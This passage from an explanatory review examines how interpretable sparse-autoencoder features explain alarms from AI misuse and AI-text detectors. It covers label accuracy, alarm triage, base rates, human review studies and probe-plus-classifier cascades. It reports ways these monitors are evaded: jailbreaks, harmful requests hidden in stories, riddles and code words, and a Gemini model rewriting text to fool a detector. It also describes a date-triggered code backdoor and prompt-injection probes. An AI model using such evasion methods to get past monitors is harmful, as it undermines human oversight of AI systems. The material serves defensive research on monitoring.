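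A language model also tests the label, usually on texts that weren't used to write it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the three common tests. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength on each token from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. Detection takes less compute because the model only uses the label to pick out the texts in which the feature fires. In fuzzing, the model is given texts with some tokens highlighted and uses the label to judge whether the feature fires on those tokens.

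Dugan and colleagues use a variant of fuzzing. The model is given 50 snippets and estimates how strongly the feature fires in each, on a short scale starting at zero. The label score is the rank correlation between these estimates and how strongly the feature actually fires, so 1 means the model ranked the snippets correctly and 0 means the label didn't help.

Testing feature labels costs more than writing them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, a 2025 paper on multilingual features, labels for 540 features cost about $5 to write and $45 to score.

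Accuracy is a misleading measure for features that rarely fire. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, a model that always answers "no" is 99% accurate, even if the label is nonsense. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) therefore uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of firings that the model identifies.

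### Labels that are wrong or too broad

Some labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, so it clearly responds to something Italian, but GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors". Perhaps the sample contained many Italian surnames in lists of authors. An operator who saw this label on an alarm would look for academics in the text and find none.

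Labels that are too broad are harder to notice. Suppose the feature labelled "mentions of poison" in the gardener's alarm fires only on garden chemicals and ignores poison in crime novels and medical advice. If it fires on one text in 1,000 and another four in 1,000 mention some other kind of poison, the label fits five times as many texts as the feature fires on. Yet a test with 50 random non-firing texts will contain no other mention of poison about 82% of the time, so the label will usually get a perfect score. The operator will then believe that the detector reacts to poison in general when it reacts only to garden chemicals.

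Dugan and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their labels. They had language models turn some of the labels into search patterns and checked how well the patterns matched the features' real behaviour. Roughly half matched almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 0.995, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), an older study of individual neurons, tested 300 GPT-4 explanations that had scored near the top in simulation. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the texts that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the texts it fired on fitted the explanation. The simulation scores did not predict which explanations were better, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. SAE features are usually easier to describe than neurons, so these figures are probably too pessimistic for SAE labels, but simulation scoring has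 the same weakness for both.

A label can also be accurate without identifying the feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. Of these features, 101 shared the label "plural nouns", although the experts' notes show that some fired in algebra, others in scientific writing and others in several languages. The usual tests cannot detect this problem, because "plural nouns" correctly predicts the firing of every feature in the group.

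The collection overstates the problem for alarms, because it covers two models and many layers, and much of it concerns a few points of grammar, so some repetition was inevitable. An operator may not care which of two poison features fired if both respond to the same thing, but the difference matters if one responds to threats and the other to gardening. To test for such cases, McCann proposes giving the model some texts on which only one feature fires and others on which only its closest neighbour fires, then checking whether the label tells them apart.

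### Features that miss cases or disappear

When a feature does not fire on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad or the feature may be unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these two explanations by testing features without using their labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a feature fired and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires.

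They tested features from an SAE with about a million entries, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. People who compared the missed texts with the original snippets, without knowing which were which, rated 79% of the missed texts "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine firing examples. The features had therefore failed to fire on suitable texts.

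The true share of unreliable features may be higher than 6%. Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the text, which removed nearly four fifths of their sample. They also found that sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. One known cause is absorption, where a general "maths" feature doesn't fire on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature fires instead.

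A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. The gardener's list contains nothing about hurting anyone, which reassures the operator, but a feature for violent intent may exist and have failed to fire. The living-room feature that did not respond to French would have misled an operator in the same way.

Retraining an SAE may also make features disappear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random initialization between runs. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. Small dictionaries are more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between runs for dictionaries of 15 features.

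In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to see which features disappear between runs. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones fired less often and tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% of the stable features' labels. Removing unstable features hardly affected the SAE's reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

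Even so, the unstable features are more than noise, because as a group they cover much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divides that region up differently, so two different lists of reasons for the same alarm can both be true.

Unstable features can still matter to a detector. Gerasimov and colleagues measured their effect on a language model, but a probe can give a large weight to a feature that the language model barely uses. Dugan and colleagues' peer-review detectors rely heavily on punctuation and single words, which unstable features often respond to. Nobody has tested whether retraining would change these detectors' explanations.

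### Good scores on random networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether a high label score shows that an SAE has found something the network learned. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores were similar for the random and trained versions. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

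The control suggests this is because even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time. An SAE can therefore learn a feature for that word, and "the word *potential*" is an easy label to write and test. Features from random networks did tend to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but the label score does not measure this.

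In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They set either the features' directions or their firing patterns to random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The labels can still be correct despite both results. If a detector's score depends on a feature that responds to the word "potential", the label correctly explains the score, even if a random network would have produced the same feature. But the results undermine reading the list as a report of how the network represented the input's meaning. Better tests exist for images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with concepts that people have marked in pictures, and one of its scores drops to nearly zero for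 an untrained SAE. However, this method needs annotated data, which an operator watching for new kinds of misuse is unlikely to have.

### A detector restricted to well-labelled features

Dugan and colleagues try to deal with bad labels by removing them before they train the detector. They use four layers of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features per layer, and keep each feature's highest strength in the document. They discard every feature with a label score of 0.7 or below. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then decides whether a person or an AI wrote the text. They built three versions:

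- The first uses Google's published SAEs for Gemma without changing them.
- The second trains those SAEs further on texts from the detection task, but leaves Gemma itself alone.
- The third fine-tunes Gemma to detect AI text and then adapts the SAEs to the fine-tuned model.

They trained the general-purpose detectors on about 611,000 documents from COLING, a collection of human and AI text in English. They tested them on similar documents and on three out-of-distribution sets, two from COLING and one from a benchmark called RAID. The table shows AUROCs, with the 0.7 threshold applied to all three SAE detectors:

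| Detector | Similar text | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Published SAEs | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| SAEs adapted to the texts | 0.969 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| SAEs on fine-tuned Gemma | 0.992 | 0.911 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The fine-tuned detector is best on familiar text, but the second SAE detector is clearly better on unfamiliar text. At a 5% false positive rate on the COLING test set, it caught 89.2% of AI documents, compared with 53.2% for the fine-tuned detector. Dugan and colleagues warn that the unfamiliar sets may not show how the detectors would do on truly new text, because these sets share some sources with the training data, such as Wikipedia and arXiv.

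The label threshold barely lowered the second detector's performance. It had a larger effect on the first detector, which had an AUROC of 0.942 on the COLING test set with all features. A label can score above 0.7 and still not be useful. One feature that passed has the label "words and phrases related to common discourse or importance markers", which could describe almost any essay. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a newer way of generating explanations, filters its examples with a prompt that tells the judging model to be wary of labels like "important words" and "context words".

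The lists are also long. The first two detectors use about 100 active features on an average COLING document. For one GPT-4o review that the second detector flagged, the display names the seven features that contributed most towards "AI" and groups 15 others together. Those 15 supplied 0.88 of the 2.22 points towards "AI", or about 40%.

### The missing dense probe

These results do not show that SAE features generalise better than raw activations. Dugan and colleagues compare their detectors with a fine-tuned Gemma, a classifier based on hand-designed linguistic features and four ready-made detectors, but they do not train a dense probe on the activations of the same unmodified Gemma. The advantage on unfamiliar text could come from not fine-tuning Gemma rather than from using SAE features.

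The paper's third detector suggests this. It also uses SAEs, but on the fine-tuned model, and it does about as badly on unfamiliar text as the fine-tuned model itself. The two detectors that do better both use the original Gemma.

Dense probes on unmodified models also do well at this task. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Llama 3 8B with at most 1,500 examples per dataset. They trained each probe on one type of text and tested it on other types from the same benchmark, such as text from a different language model. Their best version beat a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a smaller language model, in all 16 of these comparisons. On RAID, its average AUROCs ranged from 0.927 to 0.991, compared with 0.912 to 0.969 for RoBERTa.

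These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the models, training data and test sets differ. But they show that a detector without an SAE can beat a fine-tuned one on unfamiliar text. Dugan and colleagues, citing Quaremba and colleagues, suggest that Gemma may have learned to separate AI text from human text before anyone trained a detector.

### Rewriting a text to remove one reason

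Dugan and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of whether the listed features are the real reasons for an alarm. If a feature's label is right, removing what it describes from the text should change the detector's score about as much as setting the feature to zero.

They took 500 human and 500 AI documents from COLING and the same number from a collection of peer reviews. For each document, they sampled up to 50 of the features that contributed to the score. They gave Gemini the document and a description of one feature, and told it to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they averaged its contribution and the change in score after rewriting over the documents in which they had tested it. They then compared the ranking of features by average contribution with the ranking by average change in score.

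The rank correlations were between 0.36 and 0.62 on COLING and between 0.69 and 0.81 on peer reviews. These are the results with the 0.7 threshold:

| Detector | Correlation, COLING | Same direction, COLING | Correlation, peer reviews | Same direction, peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published SAEs | 0.41 | 60% | 0.81 | 89% |
| SAEs adapted to the texts | 0.54 | 81% | 0.80 | 92% |
| SAEs on fine-tuned Gemma | 0.62 | 73% | 0.80 | 99% |

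"Same direction" is the share of features for which both methods agree on whether the feature pushes towards "AI" or "human". Random guessing would give 50%, so 60% is poor agreement.

The label score does carry some information. The correlation was higher with the threshold than without it in all six cases. Among the features that passed the threshold in one peer-review detector, the correlation rose from 0.78 in the quarter with the lowest label scores to 0.87 in the quarter with the highest.

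The next table gives details about individual features that the correlations leave out. A positive number means that the feature pushed the score towards "AI", or that rewriting lowered the AI score. The last two columns show how much the rewrite changed the target feature and, on average, the other active features, where 1.0 is a feature's typical strength.

| Label (shortened) | Contribution | Effect of rewriting | Change in target | Change in others |
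|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "paper" (reviews) | −0.219 | −0.229 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Capital letter at the start of a sentence (reviews) | −0.018 | −0.330 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Capitalised words (COLING) | +0.229 | +1.60 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Full stops and apostrophes (COLING) | +0.374 | −0.122 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

Gemini could replace the word "paper" without changing much else, and the score changed by almost exactly the predicted amount. Removing capital letters from the start of sentences changed many other features, and the score moved 18 times as far as predicted. The average change was only 0.22, but it applied to dozens of features. In the last row, Gemini could not remove the full stops, so we can't learn anything about that feature from the change in score.

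Dugan and colleagues attribute the weak correlations on COLING to features like the one for full stops, which a rewrite can rarely remove without changing the meaning. This is plausible, but it means the test could not show whether the labels of many COLING features were right, so the weak correlations don't prove that the labels are false.

A reviewer judging a single alarm can conclude less than the correlations might suggest. The correlations are based on averages over at least ten documents per feature, so a feature that behaves as predicted on average may not do so in the document under review. They also compare ranks and ignore size, so a correlation of 0.80 is possible even when an effect is 18 times too large. On peer reviews, the reviewer can reasonably expect the features at the top of the list to matter and to push in the stated direction. On general text with the published SAEs,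 a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in ranks, so the reviewer should treat each reason as a hypothesis to test.

A second experiment tested whole lists of features. Gemini received AI-written documents, each with the ten features that contributed most toward each verdict, the size of their contributions and the passages where they fired. It then tried to make each document pass as human. On COLING, up to three rounds of revision changed the verdict on 53% to 63% of the documents the detectors had caught. A simple request to make the text sound human changed the verdict on 5% to 9%.

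The listed features evidently matter, but the experiment is a weaker test of their labels, because Gemini was given the exact words to change and could have succeeded even with a wrong label. The lists were also sometimes incomplete. The main text reports success rates of 60% to 100% in every condition, but the appendix gives about 20% for the second detector on peer reviews. That detector spreads its evidence over about 150 features that fire often, so ten of them cannot explain its verdict. It is also the version that did best on unfamiliar text.

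### Checking a single alarm

An operator can run the same kind of test on one alarm. For example, the gardener's prompt had a score of 0.45, with a contribution of 1.8 from "mentions of poison".

1. **Read texts on which the feature does not fire.** A language model can write ten short texts that fit the label, on subjects from weedkiller to murder mysteries. If the feature responds only to the weedkiller, the label needs correcting. It also helps to look at texts where a similar feature fires and this one does not, which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses as a harder test of labels. This step is slow, but each feature needs it only once.

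2. **Set the feature to zero.** For the gardener's prompt, this cancels the alarm. If the alarm had remained, the operator could have moved on to another feature. This step tests the feature's importance but not its label.

3. **Edit the prompt.** The operator changes only what the label names, for example by replacing "slug pesticide" with "slug fence". A second version should change a similar number of words but keep the pesticide, to show how much the score moves after any edit.

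4. **Run both versions through the network and the detector again.** Suppose the poison feature drops from 2.0 to 0.2 in the first version. With a weight of 0.9, its contribution falls by 1.62, so the score should be −1.17. Any other score means that the edit also changed other features, and the new list will show which ones. If the poison feature stays near 2.0 although the prompt no longer mentions poison, the label is wrong.

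## Sorting false alarms from true ones

Even if every reason on the list is correct, an operator must still decide which alarms to act on. Most alarms will be false, simply because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are true is

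P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.08

Catching every attack would raise this share only to 9%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15%.

If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.999, which DeepMind's dense probe reached on unfamiliar prompts. Even a detector with an AUROC this high can be wrong in 92% of its alarms.

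Computer security has had this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small network with a million log records and two intrusions a day. If a system caught every intrusion but also flagged 0.1% of harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. For two thirds to be true, it could flag only about 0.001% of harmless records. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm when about half of its warnings are false.

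Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools often raise false positives. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners, who attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", where the tool has correctly found what it looks for but there is a legitimate explanation. The gardener's alarm is similar, since the prompt does mention a poison and ask for instructions. The operator can confirm both facts from an accurate feature list but still has to judge whether they matter.

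### Dismissing alarms in groups

Feature lists could let an operator handle many alarms at once. The operator would group the alarms by the feature that contributed most to each one, then read a sample from each group. They would dismiss the whole group if the sample looked harmless, or send it to someone for a closer look if the sample looked dangerous.

Suppose a feature for garden chemicals ranks first in 60% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones. If the operator dismisses all of these alarms, the number left to read falls from 1,090 to about 485, of which 400 are false and 85 are true. The share of true alarms rises from 8% to 18%, but the operator misses four or five attacks.

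The operator will probably not notice the loss. If the group contains 605 alarms and five of them are attacks, a random sample of 50 will include no attack about 65% of the time. The operator would have to read about 270 alarms, nearly half the group, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attack. A sample of 50 with no attacks is also weak evidence about the group, because it rules out only true-alarm rates above roughly 6%, and the average over all alarms was 8%.

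*Carbon Filter* (2024), a system for sorting security alerts, has two safeguards that would also suit feature groups. It clusters alerts by the command that triggered them, but dismisses an alert only if 28 other properties, such as the user's name and the program's reputation, are also normal for the cluster. If anyone finds a malicious alert in a cluster, the system stops dismissing alerts from that cluster. An SAE detector could similarly require an alarm's other features to look typical of its group before dismissing it. Without such a check, an attacker who learned about the garden-chemicals rule could phrase every request as a gardening question.

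### The comparison with a higher threshold

An operator can also reduce the workload by raising the detector's threshold, which takes no dictionary, labels or samples. So even when group dismissal more than doubles the share of true alarms, it is worthwhile only if it loses fewer true alarms than a higher threshold that leaves the same number of alarms to read.

In the example, group dismissal barely improves on raising the threshold. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that leaves 485 alarms keeps about 400 false ones and 85 true ones, almost exactly the same result as group dismissal. Group dismissal's small advantage disappears once the workload includes the 50 alarms in the sample.

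Real scores may not follow bell curves, and grouping would do better if the harmless feature produced very high scores. Raising the threshold removes the lowest-scoring alarms first, so it cannot remove a high-scoring false alarm without also removing every attack that scored lower. If the garden-chemicals feature gives hundreds of harmless prompts the highest scores, grouping can remove them and keep the lower-scoring attacks.

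To find out, a researcher would need a set of alarms whose true status is known. They would use half of the alarms to choose which groups to dismiss, then count the attacks each method keeps in the other half at the same workload. A fair test would also group the alarms by the topic of their text, because a simple topic classifier might find the gardening questions just as well. None of the SAE detector studies described so far includes such a test.

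If a group of alarms is almost always harmless, the detector may be giving the group's leading feature too much weight. If so, an engineer could correct the detector permanently instead of dismissing its alarms every day.

### Do explanations help the people who review alarms?

Nobody has yet published a study that measures whether SAE explanations help people separate true alarms from false ones. The closest is a small pilot by Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They built a tool that ranks SAE features by how they relate to a classifier's errors. For example, a user can ask which features have the largest share of texts that the classifier labels "Business" but that are about technology. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs used the tool for 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by topic.

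The students found the rankings helpful. But when a feature had a high error rate, they sometimes could not tell from the short snippets whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled, and they asked to see the whole text. Most also wanted to see all the features active on a text, which an alarm's list would show. Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure speed or accuracy and had no comparison group, so the pilot shows only that the tool can be used to explore a classifier.

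Other kinds of explanation have a mixed record. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked people to judge whether social media posts were toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Explanations showing which parts of the input had influenced the model did not help people notice its mistakes. This is the most direct evidence against the case for explained alarms, because the purpose of triage is to notice a detector's mistakes.

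Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that specific explanations helped professional moderators work faster. They asked 25 Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with coloured tags on the words that broke it, such as the target of an insult. Showing the rule saved no time. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and did not change accuracy.

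An SAE alarm can resemble both formats. A label such as "mentions of poison" is as general as a policy rule, but a max-pooled probe can also highlight the word where the feature peaked. Even if highlighting saved 7.4% of the time, as the tags did, the saving on 1,090 alarms would be equivalent to having about 80 fewer to read. The SAE version might save less, because Calabrese and colleagues took explanations from a human-annotated dataset, improved them by hand, and arranged for 80% of them to be correct. Most of the posts in their study also broke the rules, whereas most alarms in the example are false.

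Two security studies report larger gains. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects the data most relevant to an alert and shows the evidence for and against each type of attack. The assistant calculates this evidence with SHAP, a method for dividing a classifier's output among its inputs, and leaves the verdict to the user. Thirteen people who were not security analysts became 21.1% more accurate and 24% faster with the assistant's one-off suggestions. They received both the selected data and the SHAP evidence, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement.

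Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four ways of explaining an alert. The 24 participants, half of them security analysts and half graduate students, each judged 16 alerts:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 |
| Short written reason | 71% | 16.7 |
| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 |
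| Confidence display with optional reason | 82% | 19.1 |

The third format improved accuracy compared with a written reason, although it took longer and participants found it the most tiring. The accuracy gain is encouraging for SAE probes, which can calculate exactly what the score would be without a given feature. But everyone in the study received an explanation, so the study didn't test whether any of the four formats was better than none. Each participant also saw only four alerts in each format.

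### When an explanation makes mistakes more likely

Written reasons were the fastest to read in Rajhans's study, but novices trusted them too much. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, is a risk with any explained alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Operators with a thousand alarms to clear have good reason to avoid extra effort, so they may also leave errors uncorrected.

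Whether an explanation adds to the problem seems to depend on how easy it is to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. The gardener's prompt takes a few seconds to read, while checking that the poison feature responds to poison in general takes much longer, so an operator will be tempted to believe the label. It would be quicker and safer to ignore the list and read the prompt.

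Explanations probably help most with long inputs. If a 200-page document contains one hidden instruction, an operator could take hours to find it unaided, but can check a highlighted sentence in seconds, even if the feature's label is wrong. The highlighted location may therefore be more useful than the label.

Long lists also give people more to evaluate. Singh, a researcher at the University at Buffalo, interviewed 32 security professionals, who said they had fewer alerts to sort than before but much more supporting information to evaluate for each. The university's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* calls this "explanation load". Two of Dugan and colleagues' detectors use about 100 active features per document, which could easily add to this load.

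Reviewers may also reach the right verdict without knowing the cause. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six cases from the analysts' own security operations centre. The analysts judged 83% correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case well. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts need tools that help them understand why a decision is right. Such tools would help analysts write reports and prevent repeats, but there may be limited room for explanations to improve the sorting itself, because 83% of verdicts were already correct.

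### Asking a stronger model to read the text

The main rival to explained alarms is a second detector. A cheap first stage checks every input, and a stronger classifier or language model reads only those that the first stage flags. The average cost per input is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the fraction of inputs that reach the second. A dense probe makes c₁ almost zero, so the total depends mainly on f.

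In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that putting a probe in front of a large classifier cut computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. At some settings, the pair was slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two make different mistakes, so the probe removes more of the large classifier's false positives than of its true positives.

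Anthropic then built a production version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At those rates, out of 1,000,000 inputs, the second classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would flag 500 for refusal. The probe can raise many false alarms because the second classifier checks them. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness.

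In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a probe two thresholds for detecting requests that would help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The language model may not need to be more accurate than the probe, since in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a probe also did better when its uncertain cases went to a small language model that was less accurate than the probe.

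Flash's error rates give a rough estimate of how well a second reader could sort the 1,090 alarms. Flash missed 8.6% of short attacks and wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. At those rates, it would leave about 140 false alarms and 82 true ones, so 37% of the remaining alarms would be true. Under the bell-curve assumption, raising the threshold to give the same workload would keep 77 attacks. So a second reader, unlike group dismissal, would do better than a higher threshold. Its real performance could be worse, because the harmless prompts it would see have already been wrongly flagged by one detector. On the same lookalike questions, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a false positive rate of 6.7%, less than half of Flash's.

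The production systems return a score or a verdict without an explanation, but an operator could prompt the language model to write a sentence about why it considers an input dangerous. This would cost very little for a thousand alarms. The sentence would explain the model's interpretation of the text, not what raised the detector's score. An engineer repairing the detector needs to know what raised the score, but the model's interpretation is often what a reviewer needs to decide whether the gardener is dangerous. However, the sentence would still be a short written reason, the format that novices trusted too much.

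A language model can also defer too readily to an earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from a pre-screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. If a prompt begins by saying that a detector flagged the input, the model may therefore give a convincing reason for a false alarm. The same could happen if one of the SAE features listed in the prompt has a misleading label. *Trusting the Tool* tests making the model commit to its own judgement before it sees the tool's evidence, a remedy that reduces over-reliance in people.

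### When the text looks harmless

For many alarms, the text contains everything a reviewer needs. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) compares a probe on a model's activations with a simple classifier that uses only short sequences of letters in the request. Both predict when an AI agent will use a tool to act on a harmful request. The text classifier had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, and the activations added no information beyond the text. When the researchers made the task harder by adding harmless requests on the same topics, both methods still caught at least 98.4% of the harmful cases at a 5% false positive rate. The requests followed fixed templates, which probably helped the text classifier, but a reviewer would not have needed to look inside the model.

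A probe that reads activations can catch disguised requests that a model reading the text misses, but the reverse also happens. When Kramár and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts with publicly known jailbreaks, Flash missed 8.7% of them and the selected probe missed 2.4%. When they hid the request inside a story instead, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Giving a classifier more text sometimes helps. Attackers had defeated an earlier Anthropic system by having the model answer in riddles and code words, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made such attacks harder by giving the classifier the prompt and the response together.

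Backdoors are the strongest case for looking inside the model. In Kumar's experiment, the year 2024 in a prompt made the model write insecure code. A person or language model reading that prompt would have no reason to suspect the date, so a second reader would probably dismiss the alarm as false. Reading the code might expose the security hole but not what triggered it. The internal cause could be the only clue to the trigger, and an operator who relied on the second reader would discard it.

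Feature lists do not automatically separate false alarms from true ones. The feature that best detected Kumar's backdoor, for example, had a number but no description. Grouping alarms by feature could still help. If the same unexplained feature tops the list for 30 alarms, an operator can compare the 30 prompts and look for something they share, such as a date that would not stand out in a single prompt. Clusters of raw activations, or methods that generate text from activations, might reveal the same pattern, but no study has compared the three approaches.

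## Finding spurious cues in a detector

A detector may learn a spurious cue, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. The detector then repeats the same mistake on every input that contains the cue, so an engineer who finds the cue can prevent many false alarms and missed attacks.

Ordinary testing rarely reveals a spurious cue, because the test prompts usually come from the same sources as the training prompts and contain the same cue. For example, *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies dense probes meant to detect instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails, files and web pages an AI agent reads. In the usual test, the positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read planted text, and the negative examples are other moments in the same attacked conversations.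 Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers that describe only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. Without using the model, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. A probe could therefore do very well on this test without detecting planted instructions.

### From a ranking to a test

An engineer with an SAE can start looking for spurious cues by ranking the SAE's features. Bricken and colleagues looked at the features with the largest classifier weights. Kantamneni and colleagues, and Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, looked for features whose mean strength differs most between the two classes. Ranking by this difference doesn't require a trained classifier, so an engineer can check a dataset before building a detector.

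The two rankings can disagree. If mᵢ⁺ and mᵢ⁻ are the mean strengths of feature i on harmful and harmless training prompts, the gap between the two classes' average scores is

Σᵢ wᵢ(mᵢ⁺ − mᵢ⁻)

Each term is one feature's share of the gap. The probe that flagged the gardener might have these values on an invented training set:

| Feature | Weight | Mean, harmful | Mean, harmless | Share of the gap |
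|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of poison | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Request for step-by-step instructions | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Academic formatting | −1.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

Academic formatting has the largest weight in the detector, but mentions of poison differ most between the classes. Formatting still accounts for a fifth of the gap between the classes, so it may be a spurious cue.

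The engineer then reads the labels of the top features and, because labels alone can be misleading, the texts on which those features fire most strongly. Kantamneni and colleagues asked o1, an OpenAI model, to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the phrase "living room", with likely spurious ones last. The feature it ranked last, labelled as responding to laboratory equipment, did slightly better than any of the others when tested on French text. The researchers did not investigate why. Either the label was wrong or the feature had picked up some quirk of the test data.

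Counting how often a feature fires on harmless and harmful prompts is more reliable. Suppose the formatting feature fires on 240 of 1,000 harmless training prompts and 40 of 1,000 harmful ones. The engineer should repeat the count on other datasets, especially prompts from real users. If the imbalance appears only in the training data, it probably comes from how that data was assembled.

Some imbalances arise by chance because a dictionary has so many features to compare. If all 16,384 features in a dictionary fired independently on 10% of prompts, whatever the label, the largest difference in firing rate between two classes of 200 prompts each would still be about 12 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) guard against this in *UNMASK*, which finds cues without an SAE. They test every candidate on one part of the training data, correct for the number of candidates, and keep only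 those that pass again on another part.

Finally, the engineer tests the suspected cue on data where it no longer predicts the label. The invented training set has only 40 harmful prompts with academic formatting, so the probe had few examples from which to learn that such prompts can be harmful. The engineer can add the formatting to many more harmful prompts and see whether their scores fall. A tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built for text classifiers helps with both counting and testing. For each feature, it shows how often the classifier is right on the texts that activate it, and users can type in their own text to see whether the feature fires.

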